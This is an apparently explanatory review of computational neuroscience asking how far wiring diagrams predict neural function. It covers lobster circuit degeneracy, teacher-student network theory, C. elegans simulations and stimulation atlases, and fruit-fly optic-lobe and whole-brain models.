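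Prinz and colleagues call their networks "semi-realistic" because the networks merge several cells into one and leave out two cell types. Their search shows that different settings can produce the same rhythm, but not that lobsters differ this much. *Models wagging the dog*, by Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues, critically examines the conclusion that real circuits have such disparate parameters. Prinz and colleagues also concede that a real circuit has to keep working under many neuromodulators, which could rule out some of the successful settings. But earlier measurements had found severalfold differences between animals in the membrane currents of the same identified neuron, so some of the variation is real, even if the range in the model is too wide.

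Degeneracy matters because settings that produce the same behavior can respond differently to the same change. Fyon, Franci and colleagues (2026), in *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators*, simulated a circuit that controls four legs and used neuromodulation to switch it from a gallop to a trot without changing the wiring. Applying one fixed adjustment to every neuron would be unreliable, because neurons that behave alike may have different ion channels and so react differently. Fyon and colleagues instead used a controller that measures each neuron's present properties and adjusts the neuron accordingly. It switched the gait in 200 networks whose ion-channel settings varied up to fivefold.

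The main problem degeneracy poses for anyone who wants a mechanistic equivalent is that a modeller could match the lobster's normal rhythm with one of the 452,516 successful networks and still wrongly predict the effects of a drug or an injury. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* tested a later version of the pyloric model in 100 different settings. The rhythm tolerated changes to the synapses better than changes to the cells' own membrane currents, and a connectome does not include the values of those currents.

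### How a few recordings can fill in the rest

Recording neurons gives much more information than watching behaviour. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) developed a theory of how many neurons a researcher who already has a connectome would need to record.

The researchers simulated two networks, a teacher and a student. The teacher represents the animal's nervous system, except that all of its activity is known. The student has the same wiring but different single-neuron parameters, such as gains and biases. The researchers chose some of the teacher's neurons to count as recorded, then adjusted the student's parameters, but not its wiring, until its activity matched the teacher's in those neurons. They then tested whether the activity also matched in the other neurons, which represent the ones nobody recorded in a real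 brain.

A shared connectome is often not enough to determine a network's dynamics. *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, a longer account of the same theory, reports that networks with the same wiring diagram can perform the same task with different dynamics. But once the student network matches the teacher's activity in a small subset of recorded neurons, its unrecorded neurons can match the teacher's too. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar predicted the unrecorded activity well above chance in teachers built from the wiring diagrams of two real circuits, one for movement in the fly larva and one that tracks the adult fly's heading.

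The number of neurons that must be recorded depends on the dimensionality of the activity, not on the total number of neurons. Dimensionality is the number of independent patterns needed to describe the neurons' combined activity. If 1,000 neurons each carry a different mixture of the same three signals, the dimensionality is three, and recording a handful of well-chosen neurons may reveal all three signals. The theory also ranks the neurons by how much recording each one would improve the predictions.

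The two-neuron example illustrates why this can work. If we know that g = 0.5 and see x settle at 2/3, we can use x = 1 − 0.5·y to calculate the other neuron's activity without recording it, which gives y = (1 − 2/3) ÷ 0.5 = 2/3. A real student network is harder to fit because its gains and biases are also unknown. But a network of 1,000 neurons has only 2,000 gains and biases, compared with up to a million connection weights. When Beiran and Litwin-Kumar withheld the connectome, so that the student's weights also had to be fitted, the student failed to predict the activity of the unrecorded neurons.

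This is probably the best argument for making connectomes, though the test was easier than a real experiment would be because the student had the teacher's exact wiring. A real connectome is incomplete and contains errors. The theory predicts agreement between two models, and only recordings from animals can show whether the theory holds for brains. The fly vision model of Lappalainen and colleagues is a related attempt that relies on a task instead of recordings.

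### How partial recordings can mislead

Neuroscientists often have recordings without a connectome, so they train an artificial network to reproduce the recorded activity and study that network in place of the brain. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) showed in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained RNNs* that the trained network can have a mechanism that the recorded circuit does not.

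They too used a teacher and a student, but the student had fewer neurons than the teacher and had to learn its own connection weights from the recorded part. The teachers had to add up an input over time and remember the total. A network can do this in at least two ways:

- With a line attractor, a continuous row of stable states. The input pushes the activity along the row, and it stays wherever the input leaves it.
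- With a hidden chain, in which one pattern of activity triggers the next and then fades. The memory lasts only until the activity reaches the end of the chain.

Researchers often detect a line attractor by comparing how slowly the two most persistent patterns in the fitted network fade. The score is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between their time constants, and earlier researchers had taken scores of around 1 as evidence of an approximate line attractor. A student fitted to a teacher with a line attractor scored 6.67, but a student fitted to a teacher with a chain and no line attractor still scored 6.13. Although the second student's activity resembled its teacher's, its slowest pattern seemed to last about 70 times as long as the next, and nothing in the teacher persisted like that.

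The error arises because unrecorded neurons keep sending input to the recorded ones. The student has no counterpart for those hidden neurons, so the fitting procedure reproduces the lasting activity by making the recorded neurons sustain it themselves. In another of Qian and colleagues' simulations, the same problem produced a false limit cycle, a rhythm that repeats indefinitely.

Qian and colleagues also worked out when the method does not overstate how long patterns persist, for a simplified linear network with unlimited data. If the matrix of connection weights is "normal", a condition met by every network whose connections are equally strong in both directions, the fitted student cannot contain a pattern more persistent than the teacher's slowest one. The method can go wrong in networks where one pattern strongly drives another without an equal return. Researchers have proposed chains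 of such patterns as the basis of short-term memory in the cortex, so this is a realistic concern. Other researchers have used the score to argue that line attractors in mouse brains maintain states such as aggression, which may be right, but a high score is not enough to establish it.

This result is consistent with that of Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, whose student networks also failed without the connectome. Qian and colleagues' students had to infer the wiring from a fraction of the neurons, and many different wirings fit such data. A connectome rules out most of those wirings, and recordings then provide information about the parameters it leaves out.

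### What wiring alone can rule out

A connectome can still exclude some explanations without any recordings. Suppose the map of the two neurons showed a synapse from y to x but none from x to y. Then y would settle at a steady level regardless of x, and x would then settle too. No values of g and b could make this pair act as a memory switch or alternate, because both behaviours need a loop.

But this argument depends on assumptions about the neurons. One of the PY cells that Prinz and colleagues used can remain either silent or active on its own, so it could store a memory without a loop. Neurons with no synapse between them may also still influence each other through gap junctions or neuromodulators.

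Ramaswamy and Banerjee (2018), in *Connectomic Constraints on Computation in Feedforward Networks of Spiking Neurons*, studied mathematically which computations a given wiring diagram rules out. They considered networks without loops and assumed only a few basic properties of neurons, such as a threshold, a short pause between spikes and a response only to the recent past. A computation counted as ruled out if a network with that wiring could not perform it, whatever its neurons were otherwise like, and some other network could.

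"Connectomic Constraints on Computation in Feedforward Networks of Spiking Neurons" proves that some kinds of wiring exclude certain computations. But it also proves that every network without loops, however many layers it has, has a two-layer equivalent that turns the same incoming spikes into the same outgoing spikes. So under the paper's weak assumptions about individual neurons, nobody can show that a computation requires more than two layers. To exclude more computations, researchers would have to know more about the neurons themselves.

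Wiring diagrams have been most useful for choosing between existing explanations. Ramaswamy and Banerjee cite a study of the retina that ruled out several models of how cells detect the direction of motion by combining a wiring diagram with recordings from the same tissue.

Wiring explains the most when the neurons are simple and alike. NeuroDojo's example is the eye of the horseshoe crab, which has only one type of light receptor. Because the receptors are interchangeable, their responses depend largely on how they connect. Haldan Hartline mapped those connections and showed that neighbouring receptors inhibit each other, which sharpens the edges the animal sees. Robert Barlow and colleagues later built a realistic model of the whole eye from its connections. Some of the eye's neurons also inhibit themselves, which had been puzzling, and the model showed that this filters flicker from the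 image.

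## What have simulations of the worm C. elegans achieved?

*C. elegans* is the fairest available test of whether a wiring diagram is enough to build a working nervous system. Biologists have had the wiring of its 302 neurons since 1986. Each neuron has a name and a typical position, so researchers can stimulate a neuron such as AVER in one worm and compare the result with the same neuron in another. According to *Neural Interactome*, more than 75% of the connections recur from worm to worm. The neurons' voltages also rise and fall smoothly instead of spiking, which is close to what the rate equation describes.

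Emmons writes in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits* (2024) that the functions of many of the worm's neurons are still unknown.

### Early projects

OpenWorm, an open collaboration to simulate the worm, keeps a history of earlier projects. NemaSys, which began at the University of Oregon around 1997, planned to simulate the worm's body, every neuron, every synapse and all the senses. It produced four papers on parts of the model. A project in Tokyo called Perfect C. elegans released only an initial report.

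Around 2004, a group at Hiroshima University got further with a narrower goal. They built a simulated worm, Virtual C. elegans, that successfully backed away from a poke on the head. Nobody had measured the strengths of the connections between the worm's neurons, so the group used machine learning to find values that produced this response. Because of degeneracy, meaning that many different sets of values can produce the same response, the success was little evidence that these were the worm's own values.

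David Dalrymple's Nemaload project, begun in 2011, tried to get the missing numbers from living worms. The plan was to use optogenetics, which makes neurons respond to light, to disturb the nervous system many thousands of times and record the effects. Dalrymple wrote in 2011 that it would be extremely surprising if the problem were still open in 2020. The project had ended by late 2013, and a 2025 article in the magazine Asterisk still called worm simulation an open problem.

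OpenWorm grew out of a tweet on 1 January 2010, in which the engineer Giovanni Idili resolved to simulate the whole worm brain. Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014) wrote in *OpenWorm* that the project aims to understand how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology. Their software combines models of neurons with a simulated soft body, and is modular so that other researchers can add new data.

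According to the Asterisk article, OpenWorm had made no substantial progress towards a realistic whole-brain simulation in ten years because of a lack of data. For decades, researchers learned a neuron's electrical properties mainly by patch clamping, in which an experimenter places an electrode on each cell, for about three neurons at once. OpenWorm is still active, and its design document *DD002* (2026) sets a target that the simulated worm's crawling should come within 15% of measurements from real worms.

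### A simulated worm with a body and food

In December 2024, Zhao and colleagues published BAAIWorm, a model that joins a brain, a body and an environment in a loop. According to the National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*, the simulated worm senses the concentration of food around it, its neurons respond, and they drive its muscles. The resulting movement changes what the worm senses next.

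The model's ingredients vary in how directly they come from real worms:

- **Measured:** the wiring, the electrical properties of worm neurons, and the anatomy behind the model's 96 muscles.
- **Assumed:** simplified senses, muscles in four equal groups of 24, and a simplified fluid that pushes only on the surface of the body.
- **Fitted:** the connection weights and synaptic delays, among other parameters. The team adjusted these repeatedly until the simulated neurons matched the measured electrical properties.

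BAAIWorm reproduces the way worms move. Changing its synapses changes its movement, which shows that the wiring matters in the model, but only the same change in a living worm could show whether the model has the effect right. Realistic movement is weak evidence by itself, since Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) made a simulated fly walk with a network based on the worm's connectome in *The digital sphinx*.

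Other researchers have modelled less of the animal and relied more on recordings. *A data-driven biophysical network model* (2025) covers a core group of premotor neurons that largely determine whether the worm crawls forwards or backwards, along with over a hundred neurons that send them input. Its connections come from the connectome, and its physiological parameters from brain imaging and electrical recordings. The simulated neurons switch between forward and reverse states at seemingly random moments, much as real ones do.

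*Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) describes a model that predicts a worm's movement from recordings of its neurons. To keep the problem manageable, the model assumes that the neurons are independent of one another once the worm's behaviour is known. It can therefore predict movement accurately without describing how neurons affect one another.

### Stimulating one neuron at a time

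A more demanding test of a wiring-based model is to activate a single neuron and see whether the others respond as predicted. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, collected the data for this test from 113 worms. They engineered every neuron to contain a light-sensitive protein, which let a laser activate it, and a calcium indicator, which glows more brightly when the neuron is active. Every 30 seconds, the laser activated one neuron for up to half a second while a microscope recorded the others. Each recording lasted up to 40 minutes.

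The team measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66% of all possible pairs in the head. They called a pair "functionally connected" if activating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second, by any route. Only 1,310 pairs (6%) met this standard, and 11% of those connections were inhibitory. A separate test identified pairs that were reliably unconnected. Both tests were strict, so many pairs passed neither.

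Some of the results fit the wiring diagram. Pairs of neurons joined by a synapse were more likely to be functionally connected than other pairs, and the likelihood fell as the number of synaptic steps between two neurons grew. But a large fraction of the directly wired pairs were not functionally connected.

Randi and colleagues then simulated the same experiment with a model built from anatomy. It took its synaptic weights from the connectome and its signs from gene expression, and used common assumptions about timing. They scored its predictions with R²:

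R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) ÷ (sum of squared differences from the average response)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that predicts the average response for every pair scores 0. The anatomy-based model scored below 0, even after the team chose the best factor for converting its voltages into changes in brightness. The pairs with strong predicted responses still tended to respond more strongly than the rest, but some pairs with almost no predicted response also responded strongly.

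The guessed strengths and signs might have been at fault. For example, gene expression suggests that the neuron AFD can inhibit AIY, but AFD excites it through a neuropeptide. So the team fitted the strengths and signs to their measurements, allowing only connections that are in the connectome. Agreement improved but remained poor. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans*, an earlier version of the paper, that they simplified this fit by treating the network as linear and its activity as steady. They then tested the fitted values in a model without those simplifications, so the values may not have been the best ones for that model.

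The team used the measurements to calculate a kernel for each connected pair, a rule that converts the first neuron's activity over time into the second's. A simulation using these kernels predicted which neurons would be active together in unstimulated worms better than the anatomy-based model did, especially when the simulation started from activity in just six neurons.

The experiment had limits. The engineered worms were unhealthy and crawled at about 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for normal worms, and the team held them still during the recordings. Responses also varied between trials and animals, and some changed sign.

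### Signals that bypass the synapses

Randi and colleagues suspected that some signals were travelling outside the wiring, so they repeated the experiment on 18 worms with a mutation in the gene *unc-31*. Neurons need this gene to release dense-core vesicles, which are packets of neuropeptides and other neuromodulators. Many functional connections survived, but a smaller proportion of neuron pairs were connected than in worms without the mutation. The anatomy-based model fitted the mutants somewhat better, as one would expect if the mutation had removed signals that the wiring diagram doesn't show, but the fit was still poor.

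The clearest case is RID, a neuron with few outgoing synapses, all of them weak. When the team activated RID, three types of neuron (URX, ADL and AWB) responded strongly, although the anatomy-based model predicted no response. The responses were weaker or absent in the mutants. All three types have receptors for neuropeptides that RID makes, but none receives a synapse from it. The shortest wired routes from RID to these neurons take two or three steps and depend on single synapses that appear in only one of four worm connectomes.

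The team then searched for other pairs that were functionally connected in worms without the mutation but reliably unconnected in the mutants. They found 53, about 4% of the 1,310 functional connections. Signals within these pairs were about as fast as those within other pairs, so extrasynaptic signalling can directly activate neurons within seconds as well as adjust them slowly. The true number is probably higher, because the search would miss any pair that also communicates through synapses.

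But the mutation may affect synapses as well as block extrasynaptic signals. *Loss of neuropeptidergic regulation of cholinergic transmission induces homeostatic compensation* reports that *unc-31* also helps to regulate synapses between neurons and muscles, and that muscle cells compensate when this regulation is lost. Some of the 53 pairs might therefore have lost their connection because a synapse changed. This is less of a concern for RID, because the receptors and the lack of good wired routes also suggest that it signals through neuropeptides.

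### A fitted model that uses the real wiring

In *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, Creamer, Leifer and Pillow reached a much more favourable conclusion about the connectome. Their model used recordings from the stimulation study, which Leifer had led. The model is linear, so each neuron's next state is a weighted sum of the present activity, plus noise. A weight can be nonzero only where the connectome has a synapse, and fitting sets its size and sign.

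The researchers tested the model against recordings from worms they had not used to fit it. They activated each neuron in the model and compared the other neurons' responses with the recorded ones. The model's predictions matched the real responses 92% as well as repeated measurements of those responses matched each other. The model also predicted responses between neurons that share no synapse, by passing signals through other neurons.

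The model did much worse when the researchers scrambled the connectome but kept the same proportion of connections. Allowing connections that the connectome lacks did not improve its predictions of the responses. Mi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Connectome-Constrained Latent Variable Models of Whole-Brain Neural Activity*, had already found that the real wiring helps a model predict the activity of worm neurons whose recordings it was not fitted to.

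### How both results can hold

Most of the apparent conflict disappears once we distinguish which neurons are connected from how strong the connections are. The first anatomy-based model set connection strengths from synapse counts and failed. Creamer and colleagues used the connectome only to decide which connections their model could have, and inferred the strengths from recordings. We would expect this from Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory.

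That doesn't explain why the refitted model in the stimulation study also did poorly, since it too had the real wiring and fitted strengths. A likely reason is that the fitting methods were so different. The earlier fit assumed steady activity, and its results were then put into a nonlinear model. The later one fitted the changes over time, using the same linear model that was then tested.

The scores also measure different things. R² compares predictions with the measured responses, including noise, while the 92% is relative to how well the responses repeat. If responses in two groups of worms had a correlation of only 0.5, a model whose predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with the measured responses would score 92%, yet leave most of the variation unexplained. A relative score is reasonable because no model can predict noise, but a score of 92% doesn't mean that the model predicts 92%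 of what a worm's neurons do.

Extrasynaptic signalling is harder to reconcile with the second study, in which extra connections didn't help. Perhaps it matters for only a few pairs of neurons and so has little effect on an average. The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* quotes Creamer: "for any individual connection it may be very important". Creamer also thinks differences between animals may hide some of it.

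Alternatively, the fitted model may have attributed some extrasynaptic signals to synaptic paths. No neuron in the worm's head is more than four synaptic steps from any other, so there is always a wired path to strengthen. If RID activates URX by neuropeptides, the model could produce the same response by strengthening the fragile two-step path between them. It would then predict the response correctly in most worms but wrongly predict one in *unc-31* mutants. Testing the fitted model on the mutant recordings would show how often this happens. This can't fully explain the model's success, though, because a scrambled connectome also has many indirect routes, and it did much worse.

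### Groups in the wiring and groups in the signals

Researchers often use a connectome without simulating it. They look for groups of neurons with similar connections, or for highly connected hubs, and assume these are important to how the brain works. *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network* (Dvali, Seguin and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption by comparing the wiring of 188 head neurons with the map of functional connections.

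The same method sorted the wiring into 20 groups and the functional map into six. The only group that clearly matched was in the pharynx, which has just two synaptic connections to the rest of the nervous system. The overall match was about 0.1, on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The hubs also differed, and only two neurons, AVEL and AVER, were in the most connected set in both maps.

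| | Wiring | Functional map |
|---|---|---|
| Connections among 188 neurons | 3,250 | 1,151 |
| Groups | 20 | 6 |
| How much likelier left-right partners are to share a group than not | 38 times | 2 times |
| Overall direction from sensory to motor neurons | Yes | Not detectable |

This is compatible with the fitted model's success. If neuron A connects to B and B connects to C, activating A may also affect C, and the functional map would then show a connection from A to C that isn't in the wiring. With many such paths, some excitatory and some inhibitory, the two maps can have quite different groups even if every signal travels by synapse. A simulation can follow these indirect paths, which sorting the wiring into groups misses.

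The difference may partly reflect how often each neuron was recorded. Dvali and colleagues found that neurons with more recordings tended to have more functional connections (a correlation of 0.71). But they checked that this could not explain the hubs by itself, and the mismatch between the groups persisted under stricter definitions of a connection.

### Which kinds of equivalent are these?

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which reproduces them through the same internal causes. This is close to the distinction between a behavioural and a mechanistic equivalent. By that standard, most worm models are behavioural equivalents of a small part of what a worm does.

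| Model | What it reproduces | Kind of equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual C. elegans | Backing away from a poke | Behavioural, for one reflex |
| OpenWorm | Crawling, if it meets its 15% target | Would be behavioural |
| BAAIWorm | Movement in response to food | Behavioural, with parts that could be tested against a worm's |
| *A data-driven biophysical network model* | Switching between forward and reverse activity | Behavioural, for the premotor neurons |
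| *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* | Movement, given neural recordings | Behavioural |
| Anatomy-based model of Randi and colleagues | Little beyond a tendency for some pairs to respond more | None |
| Kernel simulation of Randi and colleagues | Which neurons are active together | Behavioural, for neural activity |
| Model of Creamer and colleagues | Responses to stimulation in new worms | Partly mechanistic |

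The kernel simulation is only behavioural because its parts don't correspond to parts of the worm. A kernel from neuron A to neuron C combines every route between them, including any that pass through neuron B, so it can't predict what would happen if someone destroyed B.

The fitted linear model could make such a prediction, since its neurons and connections have counterparts in the worm. It also passed an intervention test in animals whose data were not used to fit it. But that test activated neurons, which is a milder intervention than removing them, and the fitted weights may hide mistakes of the kind described for RID. A linear model also cannot have two separate stable states, so it could not reproduce the memory switch that two mutually inhibiting neurons can form. The fitted model is probably adequate for small, brief responses but less so for lasting changes in behaviour.

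None of the models is a copy of the worm's nervous system, because nobody has measured all the values a copy would need. The anatomy-based model came closest, with general assumptions in place of the missing values. None of the models was built from an explanation either. Those that worked got important values by fitting or from recordings of the worm's neurons, and no one has yet written an account of the nervous system from which an engineer could calculate those values.

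### Measuring the whole nervous system

Several researchers now want to collect the missing data systematically. Zanichelli and colleagues describe proposals to reverse engineer an entire small nervous system, such as the worm's, by disturbing its neurons with light and working out how each neuron's output depends on its inputs. The group argues that recordings of undisturbed activity are often not enough to determine a model's parameters.

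Activating neurons one at a time isn't enough either, because it can't show that a neuron responds only when two others are active together. The 188 neurons in the worm's head form 17,578 pairs and about 1.1 million groups of three. At one stimulation every 30 seconds for 40 minutes per worm, testing every pair once would take about 220 worms, and testing every group of three once would take about 13,600. Reliable results would need many repeats, so any practical plan has to select which combinations to test or stimulate much faster.

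The Asterisk article argues for doing this work on the worm first. It calls for a simulation that responds to a poke or a flash of light as a real worm would and keeps matching real behaviour over time. Microscopes can now follow activity throughout the worm's brain, and the article proposes recording thousands of worms and using software to search for equations that fit each neuron and connection. Light reaches less than a millimetre into tissue, so larger brains will need methods that infer activity from structure. Researchers can develop these methods only where they can measure both.

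Zanichelli and colleagues recommend a similar "detail-first" strategy, but stress that data on wiring, activity and molecules should come from the same animal. Existing worm models usually combine a connectome from some animals with recordings from others, so a failed prediction may only reflect differences between worms. With all three from one animal, researchers could, for example, leave gap junctions or neuropeptides out of the model and see whether its predictions get worse.

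The worm's nervous system would keep changing even after a complete set of measurements had been made. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* points out that a worm can learn within a minute-long trial, so a map averaged over many trials cannot explain how its behaviour changes over seconds or minutes. A model of these changes would need rules for how connections change, as well as their current strengths.

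## How well do fly wiring diagrams predict what neurons do?

The fruit fly's brain has about 460 times as many neurons as the worm's whole nervous system, but one part of it is easier to model. The fly's eye consists of hundreds of nearly identical units, each with a column of neurons behind it. The columns contain mostly the same types of neurons, wired in nearly the same way, so a modeller can reuse the right values for one column in all the others. Lappalainen and colleagues used this repetition to model the motion pathways of the optic lobe, the part of the brain just behind the eye.

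### Training a model eye to see motion

The team combined several partial maps of the optic lobe into the wiring of one typical column, then repeated it across 721 columns. The resulting model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and 1,513,231 connections. Each assumption they made greatly reduced the number of unknown values:

| Assumption added | Values left to find |
|---|---|
| None: any neuron may connect to any other | 2,196,421,955 |
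| All columns are the same | 3,046,355 |
| Inputs come from at most five columns away | 384,605 |
| Only the 604 type-to-type connections in the connectome exist | 55,185 |
| For each pair of types, strength is proportional to synapse count | 734 |

The last two steps use the connectome and shrink the problem about 500-fold. Treating all columns as identical shrinks it about 700-fold, so the model depends as much on the regularity of the eye as on the wiring diagram. But the columns are not quite identical. *Imprecision in Vision* (2026) shows that cells of one type, Tm9, differ in which neurons connect to them, and cites recordings in which their responses also differ, even within one fly. A model with identical columns can therefore at best predict how a typical Tm9 cell responds.

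To find the 734 values, Lappalainen and colleagues trained the model to detect motion in clips from *Sintel*, a computer-animated film for which the true movement of every point in the image is known. The clips drove the model's light-sensing cells. A small network called the decoder took the activity of the model's other neurons as input and estimated how the image was moving at each column. Training adjusted the 734 values and the decoder together to reduce the error in these estimates. The decoder received the activity at only one instant, so the modelled fly neurons had to compare earlier and later images.

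The training used no recordings from flies, so any agreement with such recordings is a real prediction. But the choice of training task depended on earlier physiology, from which the team already knew that these pathways detect motion. Researchers with a connectome of an unfamiliar circuit would not know which task to train a model on.

Toyoda, Nishiura and Watanabe (2025), in *Developing a Digital Twin of the Drosophila Optical Lobe*, object that real flies are never given the true movement to learn from, so they trained their own model to reproduce its visual input instead. Lappalainen and colleagues used training only to find plausible parameter values, and evolution could have produced similar values in a different way. The objection would be serious if they had meant the training to explain how a fly's visual system develops.

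### Light, dark and direction

Because of degeneracy, a single trained model could perform the task with the wrong values. Lappalainen and colleagues therefore trained 50 models with the same wiring on the same task, and the models ended up with different values. The team then compared the models' predictions with results from 26 earlier studies of fly neurons.

One test was whether the models could predict if each type of neuron responds more strongly when light gets brighter or dimmer. Experimenters had established this preference for 32 cell types, and the models' median prediction was right for all 32. The model that performed the motion task best was right for 30.

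Predicting which neurons are selective for the direction of motion was a harder test. T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark edges. Each type has four subtypes, each tuned to a different direction. The models correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells are direction-selective and that their main input cell types are not.

A score of 32 out of 32 seems to show that the training worked, but a control experiment suggests otherwise. When the team gave the models the real wiring and random values for the unknown parameters, the predictions of light or dark preference were still accurate. The predictions of direction were poor. Further controls separated the contributions of the wiring and the task:

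| What the model had | Light or dark preference | Whether T4 and T5 prefer a direction | Which direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full wiring and training | Good | Good | Good |
| Full wiring, random parameters | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Training, connections and signs, but no synapse counts | Good | Good | Poor |

The likely reason is that a cell's preference for light or dark depends mainly on whether its inputs excite or inhibit it. If a cell that responds to light inhibits a second cell, the second will tend to prefer dark, whether the inhibition is weak or strong. A preference for a direction of motion depends on whether signals from neighbouring columns arrive together or one after another, and therefore on time constants and the relative strengths of connections.

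The models also required data on which individual cells connect, because they predicted poorly with data only on which cell types connect. Merging the four T4 subtypes into one type, and the four T5 subtypes into another, did not worsen the predictions. But merging all 37 excitatory types into one, all the inhibitory types into another, and all the mixed types into a third made the predictions as poor as those with random parameters.

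The models made some mistakes, such as predicting that a brief flash of light would raise the voltage of Tm4 cells, when a flash lowers it. They also made predictions that nobody had tested, including that five TmY cell types might detect moving bright edges. One of these, TmY3, gets no input from known motion detectors, so it could belong to a separate motion pathway.

Testing these new predictions would be more informative than further agreement about T4 and T5. John Tuthill, a neuroscientist at the University of Washington, told The Transmitter that most published connectome models had predicted simple functions already understood from recordings. Many cell types remain to be tested. *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* sorts about 53,000 neurons of one fly's visual system into 727 types, compared with the 64 in the model. According to a talk in the van Vreeswijk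 Theoretical Neuroscience Seminar (2025), researchers have recorded from less than 20% of the optic lobe's own cell types.

### Three answers for one neuron

T4c, one of the T4 subtypes, prefers upward motion in real flies. When Lappalainen and colleagues sorted their 50 models by how T4c responded to film clips, they found three groups:

| T4c's preferred direction in the model | Average task error |
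|---|---|
| Up (correct) | 5.297 |
| Down | 5.316 |
| None | 5.357 |

The error is the average distance between the estimated and true movement. The correct group had the lowest error, but it was only 0.4% lower than that of the group with the opposite preference. Across the 50 models, those that performed the task better also had more realistic direction selectivity (a correlation of 0.60). Task error therefore helps somewhat in choosing between models, though a 0.4% difference is weak evidence by itself.

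The upward and downward groups work in mirror-image ways. In the correct models, a bright edge excites T4c quickly through cells at the centre of its field of view. The same edge inhibits T4c more slowly through cells above the centre, mainly Mi4. An edge moving up reaches the centre first, so T4c responds before the inhibition arrives. An edge moving down reaches the upper cells first, and their delayed inhibition arrives in time to cancel the excitation.

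Another inhibitory type, Mi9, connects to T4c from the other side. In real flies, Mi4 responds to light and Mi9 to dark. The models in the downward group had these preferences swapped, so a bright edge caused inhibition from the wrong side and T4c preferred the wrong direction. The swap hardly affected performance, probably because the decoder was trained along with each model and could learn that an active T4c meant downward motion.

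The wiring and the task leave only a few possible mechanisms, so a single recording can be enough to choose between them. An experimenter who finds that T4c prefers upward motion can discard the other two groups of models, and the remaining models also correctly predict the preferences of Mi4 and Mi9. Recording Mi4 and Mi9 would likewise reveal the direction that T4c prefers. We would expect this from the theory of Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, except that here the task had already helped narrow the possibilities.

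### Why sparse wiring helps

Lappalainen and colleagues suspected that their method worked partly because each neuron connects to few others. A sparse network has fewer connection strengths to find, and probably fewer ways to perform a given task. They tested this on artificial networks, where they could check every neuron.

They first trained networks to recognise handwritten digits as stand-ins for brains, using 25 networks at each level of sparsity. For each one, they built a second network with the same connections but unknown strengths, trained it on the same digits, and compared the responses of matching neurons. The median correlation was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, and fell to 0.38 when 80% existed. When they also gave the second network a noisy estimate of each connection's strength, the correlation was above 0.9 at every level of sparsity.

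The fly model lies between these two conditions because its synapse counts give only relative strengths. Its wiring is also far sparser than 10%, averaging about 33 inputs per neuron. But the digit networks had no loops, unlike the fly's visual system. Both networks in each pair also learned exactly the same task, whereas nobody knows the fly's task that precisely.

Even when wiring is sparse, predicting what neurons do requires a way to find the connection strengths. The worm's 188 head neurons have only about 9% of the possible connections, yet the model of Randi and colleagues failed when its connection strengths came from synapse counts.

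### A whole brain with one adjustable number

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated 127,400 neurons of the fly's brain without training the model. Surprisingly, most of the predictions they tested were right.

Each neuron in this model rests at −52 millivolts. Excitatory inputs raise its voltage, and if the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron spikes, resets and pauses for 2.2 milliseconds. The effect of a spike on the next neuron is proportional to the number of synapses between the two neurons. Every synapse has the same strength, 0.275 millivolts, and this is the only value the team tuned. The other values came from earlier studies of flies.

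One synapse has little effect because the neuron's voltage responds slowly and each input soon fades. The model's equations imply that a single spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire. Most neurons therefore fire only when many inputs arrive close together.

Several of the model's assumptions are false or doubtful:

- All neurons have the same intrinsic parameters, and all of them spike.
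- Each neuron only excites or only inhibits. Glutamate always inhibits, although it can also excite in flies, while dopamine, serotonin and octopamine always excite.
- A neuron without input is silent.
- Gap junctions and neuropeptides don't exist.

Shiu and colleagues therefore did not trust the exact firing rates and asked coarser questions, such as whether activating one neuron makes another fire at all.

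Their main test was feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through, and the motor neuron MN9 lifts the largest segment. The team set synapse strength so that firing the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second would drive MN9 to about 80% of its maximum rate. This built in MN9's response to sugar but not the route the signals took. When the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 responded in only one of 100 simulations.

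Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger proboscis extension. In the model, all ten responded to sugar and eight activated MN9. Five of the ten are necessary for the fly's response to sugar. For three of these, silencing the neuron in the model reduced MN9's firing by more than 20%, the team's criterion for counting a neuron as necessary.

The team then tested 106 cell types in living flies by switching each type on with light:

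| Model's prediction | Fly lifted its proboscis | Fly did not |
|---|---|---|
| MN9 fires | 10 | 1 |
| MN9 does not fire | 4 | 91 |

The model was right for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. However, only 14 types had any effect, so predicting "no" every time would have been right for 92, or 87%. The model's positive predictions are more impressive, since 10 of the 11 were correct, although it missed four of the types that had an effect.

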